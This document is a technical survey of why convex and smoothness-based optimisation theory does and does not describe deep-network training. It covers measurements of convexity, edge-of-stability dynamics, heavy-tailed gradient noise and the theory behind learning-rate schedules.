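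The non-convex function w² + 3 sin² w satisfies the PL condition with μ = 1/32, according to Karimi and colleagues, and has L = 8. The theorem therefore guarantees that gradient descent reduces its excess loss a hundredfold in under 1,200 steps from any starting point. An older approach proved a fast rate only once the parameters were close enough to a minimum for the loss to be strongly convex. For this function, that region lies within the interval from −1 to 1, whereas the PL condition holds everywhere.

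The condition is strong, however. The double well violates it at w = 0, and the two-parameter network does so at a = b = 0. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not global minima, so these networks cannot satisfy the condition over the whole parameter space.

### Very wide networks

A network may still satisfy the condition in the region where training takes place. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue this for over-parameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples and can usually fit every example exactly.

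They first show that convexity is unsuitable for analysing such models, even close to a solution. If a function is convex, every point between two minimisers is also a minimiser. The two-parameter network has zero loss along the curve ab = 1, which contains (2, ½) and (½, 2), but the loss at their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) is 0.16. The midpoint of two solutions that are very close together also has a positive loss, though a smaller one. The loss is also flat along the curve, so the local rate of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, which needs upward curvature in every direction, does not apply.

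The PL condition can hold where convexity fails. Take n training examples and the loss F = ½‖r‖², where r lists the n prediction errors. Let K(w) be the n × n matrix whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the parameters, those of the predictions on examples i and j. This matrix is called the *tangent kernel*. The chain rule gives

‖∇F(w)‖² = rᵀK(w)r ≥ 2λ_min(K(w)) F(w),

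where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The PL condition therefore holds with constant μ wherever λ_min is at least μ. In the two-parameter network, K is the single number a² + b², which vanishes only at the saddle. With more parameters than examples, K should be singular only on a small part of the parameter space. With fewer parameters than examples it is singular everywhere.

The condition only needs to hold in a ball around the starting point that contains the whole path of training. For very small steps using the exact gradient, the path's length is at most √(2F(w(1))/μ), because the loss falls at least at a certain rate per unit of distance.

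Under the scaling that Liu and colleagues use, the second derivatives of the predictions shrink as one over the square root of the width, so in a wide network the gradients that make up K change very little as the parameters move within the ball. If the network is wide enough and λ_min is positive at the random starting point, λ_min stays positive along the whole path. Gradient descent and SGD then converge geometrically to zero training loss. SGD has no noise floor here because the gradient of every example is zero at a perfect fit. Doubling the radius of the ball requires four times the width, other things being equal.

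The data must also be non-degenerate, because two identical inputs give K two identical rows and make it singular. Very large models trained on very large datasets may have no perfect fit. For these, Liu and colleagues propose requiring the PL condition only while the loss is above some threshold, which still gives approximate convergence. Measurements are needed to determine whether real networks meet any such condition.

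Another drawback is that a network whose kernel hardly changes behaves almost like a linear model on features fixed by its random starting weights. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes, following Yang and Hu, that the infinitely wide limit with small steps learns no features, whereas practical networks do, and suggests that finite width and larger step sizes account for the difference. Yang and Hu proposed another scaling of the weights and step sizes, the maximal-update parameterisation (µP), under which infinitely wide networks do learn features. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) shows that if training converges in that limit, it converges to a global minimum. This result allows the features to change, but it still requires infinite width and does not guarantee that training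 converges.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The descent inequality needs a single smoothness constant L. The double well has one on any bounded interval but not on the whole line, since its second derivative, 3w² − 1, grows without limit. Gradient descent on the double well with a constant step size of 0.01 diverges from any starting point beyond about ±14.2.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, replace the constant with a bound that depends on the gradient. A function is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

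‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖,

where the left side is the largest curvature in any direction. The double well qualifies with L₀ = 3 and L₁ = 2. Where the gradient is large, a safe step size may have to be small, and gradient clipping achieves this by capping the length of each step.

Let M be the largest gradient norm at any point where the loss is at most its initial value. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact gradient descent with a fixed step size can take a number of steps almost proportional to M, while their bound for clipped gradient descent does not depend on M. With L₀ = L₁ = Δ = 1, ε = 0.01 and M = 10⁶, gradient descent takes at least 80 million steps in the worst case with a fixed step size, and at most about 200,000 with clipping. With noisy gradients, their bounds for both methods grow as 1/ε⁴, but only the bound for plain SGD depends on M. Clipping biases the average step because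 the size of each step depends on the current minibatch, and they handle this by assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed size.

Adam, the basis of AdamW, raises the same difficulty. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for new optimisation bounds and the proof checker Lean verifies them. One of its results covers Adam on L-smooth non-convex losses with heavy-tailed noise whose variance may be infinite. If only the moment of order α is finite, for some α between 1 and 2, Adam reaches an expected gradient norm of ε in a number of steps of order ε^(−2−α/(α−1)). This is 1/ε⁴ for α = 2, the same rate as SGD with finite variance, and 1/ε⁵ for α = 1.5. Like Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, the result applies to an iterate drawn at random.

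## Which assumptions fail when they are measured in real networks?

Each of the standard assumptions fails in at least some real networks, but some failures matter much more than others. Convexity fails mildly on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, where the convex bound still holds with a larger constant. It fails badly on ImageNet and for GPT-2, where the bound no longer holds. The curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches a limit that depends on the step size, so it is not a constant that can be known before choosing the step size. On large datasets, the loss can level off while the gradient stays well above zero. Gradient noise often has heavier tails than the theorems allow.

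### Convexity

The convex proofs need their inequalities to hold only at the points that training visits, so Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured those inequalities directly in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections, using both AdamW and SGD with momentum.

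One of their measures, the *convexity gap*, compares the current parameters w(t) with the previous ones, v, on the same minibatch z:

f(w(t), z) − f(v, z) − ⟨∇f(w(t), z), w(t) − v⟩.

For a convex loss, this quantity is never positive. Its running average stayed negative on CIFAR-10 and for GPT-2, changed sign repeatedly for BERT, and stayed positive on ImageNet.

The gap tests convexity only over the length of one step, whereas line 3 of the basic inequality compares the current point with a distant minimiser w*. For that comparison Tran and colleagues use the *convexity ratio*,

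Σ ⟨∇F(w(t)), w(t) − w*⟩ / Σ (F(w(t)) − F(w*)),

where w* is the end point of an earlier training run. If F is convex, the ratio is at least 1. On CIFAR-10 it stayed above 0.5 with both optimisers. For BERT it was below 1 but above 0.1. For GPT-2 it was negative, even though the same model had passed the local test, and ImageNet also showed a lack of convexity.

A low ratio weakens the bound that the basic inequality gives on the excess loss. Lines 1, 2 and 4 show, without using convexity, that the average of ⟨∇F(w(t)), w(t) − w*⟩ is at most DG/√T for the best constant step size. If the ratio is at least K > 0, the average excess loss is at most 1/K times that. A ratio of 0.1 therefore makes the bound ten times as large, and reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many steps. If the ratio is negative, the sum of inner products is negative and satisfies its upper bound however large the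 losses are, so the argument doesn't bound the losses.

A negative ratio means that, on average, the downhill direction led away from w*. This can happen when training is moving toward a different solution. For example, in the double well (w² − 1)²/4, gradient descent from w = −0.5 goes to the minimum at w = −1. The ratio at the starting point is 1.33 if w* is that minimum, but −4 if w* is the other minimum, at w = 1. The GPT-2 result therefore rules out the convex argument only for the reference point used, and another might have given a positive ratio.

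Other measurements also suggest that the loss is nearly convex over short distances and less so over long ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports only a little negative curvature throughout training, and the loss always looked convex between two alternative SGD updates from the same point. But it also cites earlier experiments in which the loss rose considerably along the straight line from early parameters to final ones. By contrast, *No Wrong Turns* (Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, 2023) studied how gradients line up with the direction of the solution in image classification, segmentation and language modelling, and found no significant obstacles on the path. Bu and colleagues likewise describe training as convex-like after a short initial period.

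### The edge of stability

Proofs based on smoothness assume a fixed smoothness constant L and require a step size below 2/L, or often 1/L. Tran and colleagues estimated L by dividing the change in a minibatch's gradient between consecutive iterates by the distance between those iterates. The estimates stayed bounded in every run, but many were between 10³ and 10⁶, which puts 2/L between 0.002 and 0.000002. The estimates also depended on the schedule, rising when the step size fell. At a constant step size, they usually dropped quickly, then climbed and levelled off.

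Cohen and colleagues had described this pattern in 2021 for gradient descent with exact gradients. They tracked the *sharpness* λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction. With step size η, each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement shrinks only while λ is below 2/η. In their networks the sharpness rose during training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η and hovered there. This regime is called the *edge of stability*. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an example in which a three-layer network learned CIFAR-10 at a step size of 0.5 and its sharpness levelled off near 4, which is 2/η.

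Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why training does not diverge there, as it would on a quadratic. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) summarises their mechanism, *self-stabilisation*. A simple illustration is the loss F(x, y) = ½yx², whose curvature along x is y. At η = 0.5 and y = 4.2, a step multiplies x by −1.1, so x grows while alternating in sign. The slope along y is ½x², which is positive for either sign of x, so every step also lowers y, by x²/4. Once y is below 4, x shrinks again. In a network, progressive sharpening then pushes the curvature back up.

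At the edge of stability, the descent inequality no longer guarantees progress, because its lower bound on the decrease in loss is zero when L = 2/η. The loss may rise on some steps, although it still falls over longer periods. A smaller step size restores the guarantee only until the sharpness reaches the new, higher limit.

In 2025 Cohen and colleagues proposed replacing the oscillating path with a smooth one, the *central flow*. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes it as gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this flow from gradient descent for losses shaped like a sharp valley, including when several eigenvalues are at the edge.

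The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in the experiments of *Edge Flow* (2026) on a convolutional network, the sharpness first overshot this limit and later settled somewhat above it, once several eigenvalues had reached the edge. *Edge Flow* models the size of the oscillation with a separate equation, which reproduces the overshoot. Most of this work assumes exact gradients, but *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends self-stabilisation to SGD. These models describe the path of training, and bounding the final loss is a separate problem.

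### Curvature in language models

Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size along the current update that would raise the loss. Finding η_c takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with AdamW and a WSD (warmup-stable-decay) schedule. For AdamW, the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after the optimizer rescales the parameters, and its limit also depends on momentum. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, ignoring a small correction for weight decay, the limit is 38/η instead of 2/η. The rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the step size was constant, and rose during the cooldown. They also examined checkpoints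 of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Their substitute measure of sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose for the rest of training while the step size was decreasing.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that sharpness started high and then fell steeply in models of 93 and 170 million parameters. They describe this as contrary to progressive sharpening. When they cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled because the step size grew before the sharpness had fallen. Later in training, smaller batches, which have noisier gradients, led to flatter regions.

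The early fall is compatible with what Kalra and colleagues found. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) saw a similar fall in a 70-million-parameter model, followed by progressive sharpening and then the edge of stability. The initial phase accounted for about 20% of the total reduction in loss. The studies differ more on what happens later, where Zhou and colleagues emphasise the batch size and Kalra and colleagues the step size.

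Relaxed smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient norm, fits some of these runs much better than a fixed L. *Gluon* (2025) tested a version with separate constants for each layer on a GPT-type model with 124 million parameters and found that it fit closely along the training path. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, reports that L₀, the constant part of the bound, was close to zero in every layer, so the estimated curvature was roughly proportional to the gradient norm. The estimated curvature also varied widely between layers.

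These estimates compare gradients from different minibatches, so they mix the effect of curvature with sampling noise. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) tested a more general form of the bound with full-batch gradients and still found strong agreement.

Relaxed smoothness fits early training poorly because the gradient norm sometimes rises while the curvature falls. Step sizes based on its bound then shrink just when practitioners are increasing them. Alimisis and colleagues therefore bound the curvature by H₀ + H₁(F(w) − inf F), which falls as the loss falls. In language models of 70 to 410 million parameters, their curvature estimates followed this linear relationship for much of early training. These estimates again used different minibatches, so noise may account for part of the fit.

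### Steps that overshoot

Tran and colleagues also measured the slope of the next minibatch's loss along the step just taken:

⟨∇f(w(t+1), z(t+1)), w(t+1) − w(t)⟩.

If this *update correlation* is positive, the step has gone past the lowest point in its direction. Its average was positive in almost every deep-learning run, although the loss fell overall. Tran and colleagues conclude that the usual smoothness-based analysis, which predicts negative values, does not explain why training works.

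Noise alone can make the correlation positive, so that conclusion seems too strong. On a quadratic with Hessian H, the expected correlation equals the expected change in loss plus the average of ½sᵀHs, where s is the step. The second term is positive and can outweigh a small decrease in loss. In the coin-toss example with η = 0.1, the correlation averages about 0.005 at the noise floor, even though the loss is convex and smooth. The measurement still shows that the steps were too large or too noisy for proofs in which nearly every step makes progress.

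### Gradients that do not vanish

The non-convex theorems guarantee a small gradient, but in the ResNet-101 and Transformer-XL runs of *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, the loss levelled off without the gradient becoming small. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller steps and longer training did not make the gradient vanish. They also ruled out non-differentiability as the cause, because Transformer-XL is differentiable and showed the effect even more clearly.

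Noise inflates a gradient norm estimated from few examples. On ImageNet, the estimate fell from 2.68 with about 600 images to 0.70 with about 160,000. It had almost stopped falling at that sample size, so the remaining gradient was real.

Zhang and colleagues explain the flat loss using the distribution of the parameters rather than a limit of the parameters themselves. A distribution is *invariant* if one SGD step leaves it unchanged. In the coin-toss example at a constant step size, w never converges, but its distribution approaches an invariant one, so the expected loss stops changing.

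For networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, they prove a weaker result without assuming smoothness. If the weights start in a certain region, weight decay keeps them there, so the loss is bounded and cannot keep falling at a steady rate. Over n steps, the average expected change in loss per step shrinks as 1/√n, with high probability. The theorem does not determine the level at which the loss flattens out, or even guarantee that the time average of the loss has a limit.

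The same approach partly explains why the loss drops after a cut in the step size. Unless the invariant distribution consists entirely of stationary points, a small enough step size lowers the expected loss on the next step, though the theorem covers only that step.

Zhang and colleagues also argue heuristically that the mean square of the remaining gradient should be roughly proportional to the product of the step size, the sharpness and the mean square of the minibatch gradient. On a quadratic, the curvature is fixed, so a smaller step size means a smaller gradient. At the edge of stability, however, the sharpness rises as the step size falls, and their product stays about the same. This may be why smaller constant step sizes left ResNet-101 with larger gradients, as well as more noise and higher sharpness.

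### Gradient noise

Most of the theorems assume that the gradient noise has a variance of at most σ². A common test is to estimate the noise's *tail index* α, for which the probability of noise larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α). If α is below 2, the variance is infinite.

Many recent estimates of the tail index are below 2. Measurements in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) on a 70-million-parameter language model are consistent with an index of about 1.5. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports 1.12 to 1.25 for a small image classifier. For a 287-million-parameter language model, it reports values near 2 for the attention matrices but only 1.18 to 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks. The bounded-variance assumption may therefore be reasonable for some layers of a network and poor for others.

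With infinite variance, the basic inequality would give no useful bound, because the last term of line 2 would be infinite after a single step. Other methods still have guarantees, but weaker ones. For example, the bound of Tyurin and colleagues for Adam worsens from 1/ε⁴ at α = 2 to 1/ε⁸ at α = 1.2.

These figures probably overstate how much heavy tails matter in practice. A finite dataset has only finitely many possible minibatch gradients, so their variance is finite, though rare examples may dominate it. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also pools many coordinates into one estimate, and a mixture of light-tailed coordinates with very different scales can look heavy-tailed. Gradient clipping, which is common in language-model training, also limits the effect of extreme gradients.

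The size of the noise also changes during training. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found that it grew in proportion to the gradient norm in GPT-type models. In Zhang and colleagues' main ImageNet run, however, the noise increased while the gradient norm stayed roughly level, so this is not a general rule. Some theorems, such as Weissmann's, allow for such changes, but a noise level measured at one step size may be wrong for another.

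### Fresh examples and repeated ones

Line 2 also assumes that each minibatch is a fresh random draw, as in a single pass through randomly ordered data. Most runs with several epochs (passes through the data) shuffle the data and use every example once before reusing any, so each minibatch depends on the earlier ones in that epoch.

This can help training. In the coin-toss example, each epoch uses the two examples 1 and −1 once each in random order, so the second step undoes most of the first step's noise. At η = 0.1, the expected excess loss at the end of an epoch settles at about 0.00015, compared with 0.026 for independent draws.

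Repeating the training examples can also remove all the gradient noise, but only if the model comes to fit every example. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run but not on ImageNet.

The order of the data may matter too. Tran and colleagues found positive update correlations in every case except GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, where the sign changed when they shuffled the data. They leave the cause open, but neighbouring minibatches may have contained similar text, so that a step computed on one was also a good step for the next. Reinforcement learning departs further from independent sampling, because the policy generates its own training data.

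### The assumptions side by side

The line numbers in the table refer to the proof of the basic inequality. A vanishing gradient is a conclusion of the non-convex theorems, but people often rely on it as if it were an assumption.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What is observed | What the failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity along the path | Line 3 | Ratio above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for BERT; negative for GPT-2 | A factor of 1/K if the ratio is at least K > 0; the whole bound if it is negative |
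| A fixed smoothness constant L | Descent inequality; step-size limit 2/L | Sharpness often rises to about 2/η | The guaranteed decrease at each step |
| Curvature bounded by the gradient norm | Analysis of gradient clipping | Close fit in a model of 124 million parameters; can fail early in training | Misleading advice about warmup |
| A vanishing gradient | Conclusion of the non-convex theorems | True on CIFAR-10, false on ImageNet and WikiText-103 (Transformer-XL) | The gradient norm as a test of whether training has settled |
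| Bounded noise variance | Last term of line 2; descent inequality | Tail indices from about 1.1 to 2; noise varies with the step size | Slower guaranteed rates, or none for plain SGD |
| Independent, fresh minibatches | Middle term of line 2 | Later epochs reuse examples | The guarantee for new examples, but not necessarily speed on the training loss |

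## Why does convex theory predict the loss curves of deep networks?

Nobody has a complete explanation, but the prediction may not require full convexity. In the last-iterate bound, the final loss depends on how far the parameters have travelled and how much gradient noise the later steps have left uncorrected. Other simple models of training depend on the same two quantities and produce similar curves. They differ from the convex bound in how the best peak step size changes with run length, and measurements on networks do not settle which prediction is right. The convex bound is least useful for the start of training, because it gives no reason for a warmup.

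### The bound and the loss curves

Schaipp and colleagues evaluated Defazio and colleagues' bound at every step of a run, with D = G = 1. They compared it with validation losses from a 210-million-parameter Llama-type language model that Hägele and colleagues had trained with AdamW. The curves have almost the same shape. Under a cosine schedule, the bound and the loss both fall smoothly. Under WSD, both fall slowly while the step size is constant and then drop steeply during the cooldown.

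The drop in the bound during the cooldown comes from the noise terms. For a run of a million steps with a cooldown in the last fifth and the best peak step size for that schedule, the bound falls from 5.1 DG/√T when the cooldown starts to 2.2 DG/√T when it ends. Noise accounts for about three quarters of the bound at the start of the cooldown. The older bound for the average or the best iterate has no such drop, so the match with deep networks' loss curves depends on last-iterate theory.

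The drop also depends on gradients staying large. When Schaipp and colleagues assumed that gradient norms fall as 1/√t or 1/t, the drop was no longer clearly visible. This dependence on large gradients fits the finding that gradients often do not vanish on large datasets.

An upper bound can have a different shape from the loss it bounds, so they made two further checks. For runs of 60 steps, they computed the worst loss that any convex Lipschitz function can produce, and it also dropped during the cooldown. They then ran gradient descent on a two-parameter convex problem, minimising the largest of 20 absolute errors, and the actual loss dropped too.

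The bound also agrees with several rules that practitioners had found by trial and error:

- The best peak step size falls as 1/√T.
- The best peak for cosine is about twice that for WSD. The peaks in the 210-million-parameter runs were 0.001 and 0.0005.
- If one tunes the peak, the best cooldown takes up the whole run, which is linear decay. At a fixed, low peak, a shorter cooldown is better.
- A cosine schedule works best when it reaches its end exactly at the end of the run.

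Most of this evidence comes from AdamW, while the theorem is about SGD. Schaipp and colleagues therefore also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet using SGD with momentum. As with AdamW, the loss dropped during the cooldown, and the best peak step size for the cosine schedule was about twice that for WSD.

### Using the bound to choose a schedule

A stricter test is to use the bound to improve a new run. Suppose a WSD schedule tuned for 50,000 steps is extended to 100,000. The best peak step size for the longer run is lower by a factor of √2, but the first 40,000 steps have already used the higher value, so the remaining steps need an even lower one. According to the bound, the step size should fall to 0.525 of its old value if the run is doubled and to 0.375 if it is quadrupled.

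Schaipp and colleagues tried this on models of 124 and 210 million parameters. Compared with continuing at the old step size, the adjustment lowered the final validation loss by about 0.01. Judging by the slope of the loss curves, the unadjusted run would have needed about 6,000 more steps (6%) to close that gap at 100,000 steps, and about 14,500 more (7.25%) at 200,000. After the reduction in step size, however, the loss fell more slowly than the bound predicted.

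The second test transferred a tuned step size from one schedule to another. According to the bound, the best peak step size for linear decay is about twice (e^0.7 times) the best peak for WSD with a 20% cooldown. The ratio measured in the 124-million-parameter model was almost exactly the same. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. These losses come from single runs and differ by about 0.01, so the close match over the whole range of cooldown lengths is stronger evidence than either final loss.

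Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why a convex theory matches non-convex training. They add that their result for SGD cannot account for differences between optimisers, and that comparing the bound with validation loss makes sense only when training and validation loss are nearly equal, as in single-pass training.

### What a good fit can confirm

Bu and colleagues tested the same formula on more models and optimisers, but they fitted its three constants (the distance D, the gradient bound G and the minimum loss) to the data instead of measuring them. They say they "renounce the physical meaning of these quantities".

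The formula's constants were fitted on half of each run and used to predict the other half. The runs covered ResNet-18 on ImageNet with SGD and AdamW, and GPT-2 with AdamW and a variant of Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. The formula accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss in every case (R² ≥ 0.95). One schedule raised and lowered the step size in cycles, and the loss rose and fell with it as predicted.

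If the peak step size in a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, the formula implies that the final loss is a constant plus a multiple of 1/√T. In 240 runs of GPT-2 models, this relation held from about 2,500 steps onwards and extrapolated to runs about 80 times as long. The best step size for a model of 0.1 billion parameters also carried over to one of 7 billion, 70 times larger. The constant and the multiple depend on model size, so the extrapolation across model sizes applies to the step size and the form of the relation, but not to the value of the loss.

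These fits confirm how the loss depends on the step-size schedule, but they do not confirm that the loss is convex. The formula reproduces the cooldown drop and the cycles from the step sizes alone, whereas a smooth curve through the early losses would miss both. With D and G as defined in the theorem, the formula is an upper bound on a convex loss. The fits use three free constants instead, so any other theory with the same dependence on the schedule would fit equally well.

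A high R² is much weaker evidence for the exponent in 1/√T. Bu and colleagues fitted the 1/√T law to published losses from the Chinchilla language models and found an R² of at least 0.978 at every model size. But Besiroglu and colleagues, who had reconstructed those losses, found that the loss above its floor falls as the number of training tokens to the power −0.37, rather than −0.5. Even if −0.37 were exactly right, fitting the 1/√T law to eight horizons spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range would give an R² of 0.994. The fitted floors are not very precise either. The floor is 2.016 for the model with 3 billion parameters and 2.053 for the model with 12.6 billion, although the larger model should be able to reach a lower loss.

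The formula's fit to GPT-2 also conflicts with direct measurements of convexity, because Tran and colleagues found a negative convexity ratio for that model. Part of the explanation may be that most of the cooldown drop comes from a part of the proof that does not involve the distant minimiser. As Bu and colleagues note, that part needs convexity only between pairs of points that the run visits. GPT-2 passed the convexity test over single steps, but nobody has shown that it would pass over the thousands of steps in a cooldown.

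Overfitting sets another limit. When it was severe, the formula still predicted Bu and colleagues' training losses but no longer their test losses.

### The river valley

Wen and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the success of WSD, based on the shape of the loss. *Through the River* (2025) describes this shape as a winding ravine, with steep walls on both sides of a nearly flat river bed. Large steps carry the parameters quickly down the river but also make them bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss high. The cooldown stops the bouncing and reveals the progress made along the river.

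A straight river is enough to show the effect. Take

F(x, y) = ½x² − 0.01y,

where x is the position between the walls and y the position along the river. Let the gradient in x have noise of variance 1, and start at x = y = 0. Each step lowers the river's part of the loss by 0.0001η, while the bouncing soon adds η/(2(2 − η)), the noise floor of a quadratic.

| Step size | Loss after 1,000 steps | Loss after 10,000 steps | Without the bouncing, after 10,000 steps |
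|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | −0.074 | −0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | −0.0075 | −0.010 |

After 1,000 steps the larger step size looks worse, even though it has moved the parameters ten times as far. A short cooldown at the end would remove most of the bouncing and bring the loss close to the value in the last column.

This function is convex, so the river valley and the convex bound don't really conflict as explanations of the drop. They differ when the river bends, because a convex loss cannot have a flat, curved valley floor with higher ground on both sides. The two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has such a floor, the curve ab = 1. A bend would also explain why the loss can look convex over short distances and still rise along the straight line from early parameters to late ones.

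Wen and colleagues also suggested where the valley comes from in language models. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) summarises their result that, in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it, the more predictable tokens shape the flat direction. This cannot fully explain the cooldown drop, which also occurs in image classifiers.

The direct evidence for the valley is mostly visual. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plots the loss along two directions, one from the model at the start of the cooldown to the final model and the other along the optimiser's recent steps. The plots show a valley early in the cooldown that fades later. But a convex quadratic with very unequal curvatures would also produce a valley in such a plot, so these plots are not evidence for the river account over the convex one.

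According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), momentum helps mainly by permitting a larger step size. It does not itself speed up travel along a very flat, slowly turning river.

### Schedules from the spectrum of the data

Two papers from 2026 replace the worst case with a specific model of the data and then calculate the best schedule for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, study single-pass SGD for a linear model with infinitely many fixed features and noisy labels. The curvature of the loss along the j-th feature direction falls as j^(−q), with q > 1. Let τ be the sum of all the step sizes and R(t) the sum of those after step t. Up to constants, the expected excess loss at the end of the run is

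τ^(−p) + Σ η(t)² / (1 + R(t))^(2 − 1/q).

Li and colleagues call this a *functional scaling law* because it gives the loss as a function of the whole schedule. The first term is the part of the target that the model has not yet learned, and harder tasks have a smaller p. The sum adds up the noise from each step, after later steps have reduced it.

They find the best schedule in three stages:

1. Hold τ fixed, so that only the noise matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise is smallest when the step size falls roughly as (1 − t/T)^(2q−1), and it is then about τ^(1/q)/T.
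2. Choose τ to balance this noise against the unlearned part, τ^(−p).
3. Compare the resulting peak, which is about τ/T, with the largest stable step size.

If p is above 1 − 1/q, the task is "easy". The best peak step size then falls as runs get longer, and the step size should decay from the start. If p is below 1 − 1/q, the task is "hard" and the calculated peak would be unstable, so the best schedule stays at the stability limit for most of the run and decays only at the end, much like WSD without the warmup. For q = 2, the border is p = ½. With p = 1, the best peak is proportional to T^(−1/3) and the excess loss falls as T^(−2/3), where T is the number of steps. With p = ¼, the excess loss falls only as T^(−1/4), and the cooldown takes up a fraction T^(−1/6) of the run, which is a tenth of a million-step run, ignoring constants.

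Like Grimmer and Shen's exact worst case for smooth convex losses, the formula has one term that depends on the sum of the step sizes and one noise term per step. With p = 1 and q = 1, at the edge of the range that Li and colleagues allow, it matches that worst case up to constants, and the best schedule is linear decay with a peak proportional to 1/√T. The convex theory may therefore predict loss curves well because it depends on the schedule through the same kinds of terms as models of typical problems, even if its exponents are wrong for a particular network.

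The exponents matter when the horizon is unknown. In the worst-case convex theory, a schedule that does not depend on T worsens the last iterate's guarantee by only a factor of order √(ln T). In the regression model, a fixed non-increasing schedule cannot converge faster than T^(−p/(p+1)), even if its peak is retuned for every horizon. For p = 1 and q = 2, the rate is T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−2/3), or 0.001 instead of 0.0001 after a million steps, ignoring constants.

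*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) derives the same two regimes for a similar model and presents them as an alternative to the river valley. Bordelon and Mori also looked for both regimes in networks. They trained a ResNet with SGD on an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, using a schedule that decayed to zero, and found that the best peak step size was about the same at every horizon, as the model predicts for a hard task. When they trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2-type model with Adam and a cosine schedule, the best peak step size fell as the horizon grew, as the model predicts for an easy task.

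The ResNet result counts against the convex bound, which implies a peak proportional to 1/√T for every task. The exponent also varies across earlier measurements. Bu and colleagues assume an exponent of 0.5, but they cite studies of language models in which the best peak falls as 1/T^0.125, or with exponents anywhere from 0.32 to 0.70. The regression models can accommodate all these values because they allow any exponent between 0 and 1. Nobody has yet measured p and q for a language model and used them to predict its exponent in advance, which Bordelon and Mori leave as future work.

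Li and colleagues tested how the best cooldown depends on task difficulty. A ResNet-18 learning all 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 did best with a cooldown lasting 40% of the steps after warmup. When it only had to separate animals from everything else, it did best when the step size decayed throughout those steps. In a small network fitting a curve, the best cooldown was again shorter for the harder target. Each comparison used the same peak step size for both tasks. Under the convex bound, the best cooldown is also shorter when the peak is below its best value, so the results might be due to the tasks having different best peaks rather than different difficulty.

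These are linear models trained with SGD, and Bordelon and Mori point out that the models describe networks only when the features hardly change. In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) study signSGD, which is closer to Adam and uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Their labels contain no noise, so SGD's gradient noise shrinks with the loss. SignSGD's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so its noise persists at a constant step size. A WSD schedule reduces that noise, and it improves how the loss scales with compute when the curvatures fall quickly and the target is hard to learn.

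### Ten million training runs

In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) searched for good schedules without relying on any of these theories. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps and an 8-million-parameter language model on WikiText-103 for 1,600 steps. For each family of schedules, they drew thousands of random shapes for CIFAR-10 and about 600 for WikiText-103. They tried every shape with 16 peak step sizes and several random seeds, then retrained the most promising ones with 100 seeds. The CIFAR-10 search alone took more than 10 million runs.

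The best flexible schedule shapes outperformed the popular schedules. On CIFAR-10, they reached a median training error of 6.3% to 6.4%, compared with 9.2% for cosine with a tuned warmup and peak. The gain was smaller on WikiText-103, where perplexity fell from 27.2 to between 26.6 and 26.7. Once a schedule had both a warmup and a decay, its peak step size mattered far more than its exact shape.

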